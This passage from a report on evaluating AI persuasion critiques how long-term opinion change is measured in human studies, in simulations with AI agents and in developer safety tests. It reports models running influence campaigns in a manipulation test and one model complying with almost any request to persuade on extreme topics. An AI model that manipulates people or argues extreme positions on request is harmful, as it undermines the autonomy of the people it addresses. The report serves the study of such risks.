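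With four sets of answers per person, researchers can study whether people report more or less change over the weeks, and whether personality or trust in AI is related to that change. But Talk2AI has no opinion rating from before each chat and no group that had neutral conversations. A person who reports a large change in week one and a small one in week two may have kept the first change, or may have lost it and then resisted persuasion in the second week. The researchers also kept only the 770 people who completed every session and survey, 29% of the 2,644 who registered. People who disliked arguing with a chatbot probably left early.

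The charity could fix the first problem by asking for a rating before and after every chat. The rating at the start of the second session would also serve as a one-week follow-up to the first. If a woman's rating rises from 50 to 60 in the first session and starts the second at 54, she has lost six of the ten points. The charity still needs the neutral group to know how much of the change was due to the chatbot.

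To learn whether effects accumulate, the charity could randomly assign some people to four persuasive conversations and others to one persuasive and three neutral ones, so that everyone spends the same amount of time with the chatbot. If the first group shows no more change after six months than the second, repetition adds little.

### Simulated people and AI agents

Developers would save a lot of time if a language model could replace the person at the follow-up. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) ran what seems to be such a test. They asked AI models for their position on a controversial claim, gave them an argument for the opposite side and asked again. After eight unrelated questions and answers, they asked a third time and counted a change as persistent if the model still gave its new position.

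| Model | Changed and stayed changed, no tactic | Changed and stayed changed, five tactics | Share of changes that lasted, no tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 52% | 63–69% | 64% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 33% | 42–46% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 66–81% | 99% |

Many positions changed and stayed changed even when the researchers used no persuasive tactic. With Llama, every tactic produced fewer persistent changes than no tactic did. A high rate of persistence in a model therefore doesn't show that an argument was convincing.

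The last column is the closest equivalent to a retention ratio, and it ranges from 64% to 99% across models. A developer who used these models as simulated donors could get very different answers about durability depending on which model they chose, and couldn't tell from the simulation which one was closest to a human donor.

Asking a model eight unrelated questions also doesn't reproduce the effect of a month's delay on a person, because the earlier conversation remains in the model's context and it can draw on every word of the argument when it answers again. A developer can add forgetting and opposing arguments to a simulation, but the result then depends on how much of each the developer adds. Jeong and colleagues wanted to know whether persuading an AI agent changes how it carries out later tasks. The test makes sense for that purpose, since they weren't trying to imitate people.

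Simulations can still help a developer find bugs or discard a chatbot that insults people. Before using a simulation to predict lasting change, the developer would have to show that it reproduces the results of real follow-ups, including for tactics that weren't used to build the simulation.

### What AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute measure

Some developers already test whether their models can manipulate people, but only some published evaluations use human participants, and these track participants for different lengths of time.

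Google DeepMind (2026) describes experiments like Akbulut and colleagues' as the foundation of its tests for harmful manipulation, including those of Gemini 3 Pro. The experiments measured beliefs and real choices, including whether participants signed what they thought was a genuine petition or gave up part of their bonus. The results varied by subject and country, with the strongest effects in finance and the weakest in health, so a developer can't assume that one test covers every use. But the researchers took all the measurements in one session.

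Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports a test in which the model runs an influence campaign. A version without the usual safeguards scored in the range Anthropic associates with its second tier of concern about harmful manipulation. The company called the result inconclusive because the test appeared to have become too easy and the targets were simulated. That is reasonable, because the score doesn't measure whether the campaign would change anyone's mind for even a day.

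Other tests measure only whether a model attempts to persuade. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied with requests to persuade people on extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. A refusal is useful evidence about safety, but not about how long persuasion lasts when the model does try.

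The longest follow-up comes from research involving the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI.

| Evaluation | Who or what the model tried to influence | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Akbulut and colleagues) | 10,101 people | End of the session |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | Simulated targets | No people to follow up |
| AI and real petitions (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 14,779 people | End of the session |
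| AI against expert persuaders (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 6,923 people | 4.5 to 10 months later |

An earlier political persuasion study that the institute helped run also contacted participants after a month. Follow-up is therefore possible at this scale, though it isn't yet routine in model testing.

Developers can't wait six months to release each model they test, but they could release it based on the immediate results and keep contacting the participants. Within a year they would know whether the versions that persuaded people most at first also had the largest lasting effects. They could use the same data to check a surrogate index.

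Google DeepMind's experiments were already close to the necessary size, with about 3,370 people in each of three conditions across all nine studies. If 40% had answered a later survey, and the effects in the nine studies were similar enough to combine, the researchers could have detected a lasting difference of about 2.2 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 20. Because participants had been debriefed, the survey would have measured how much of the influence remained after the debriefing.
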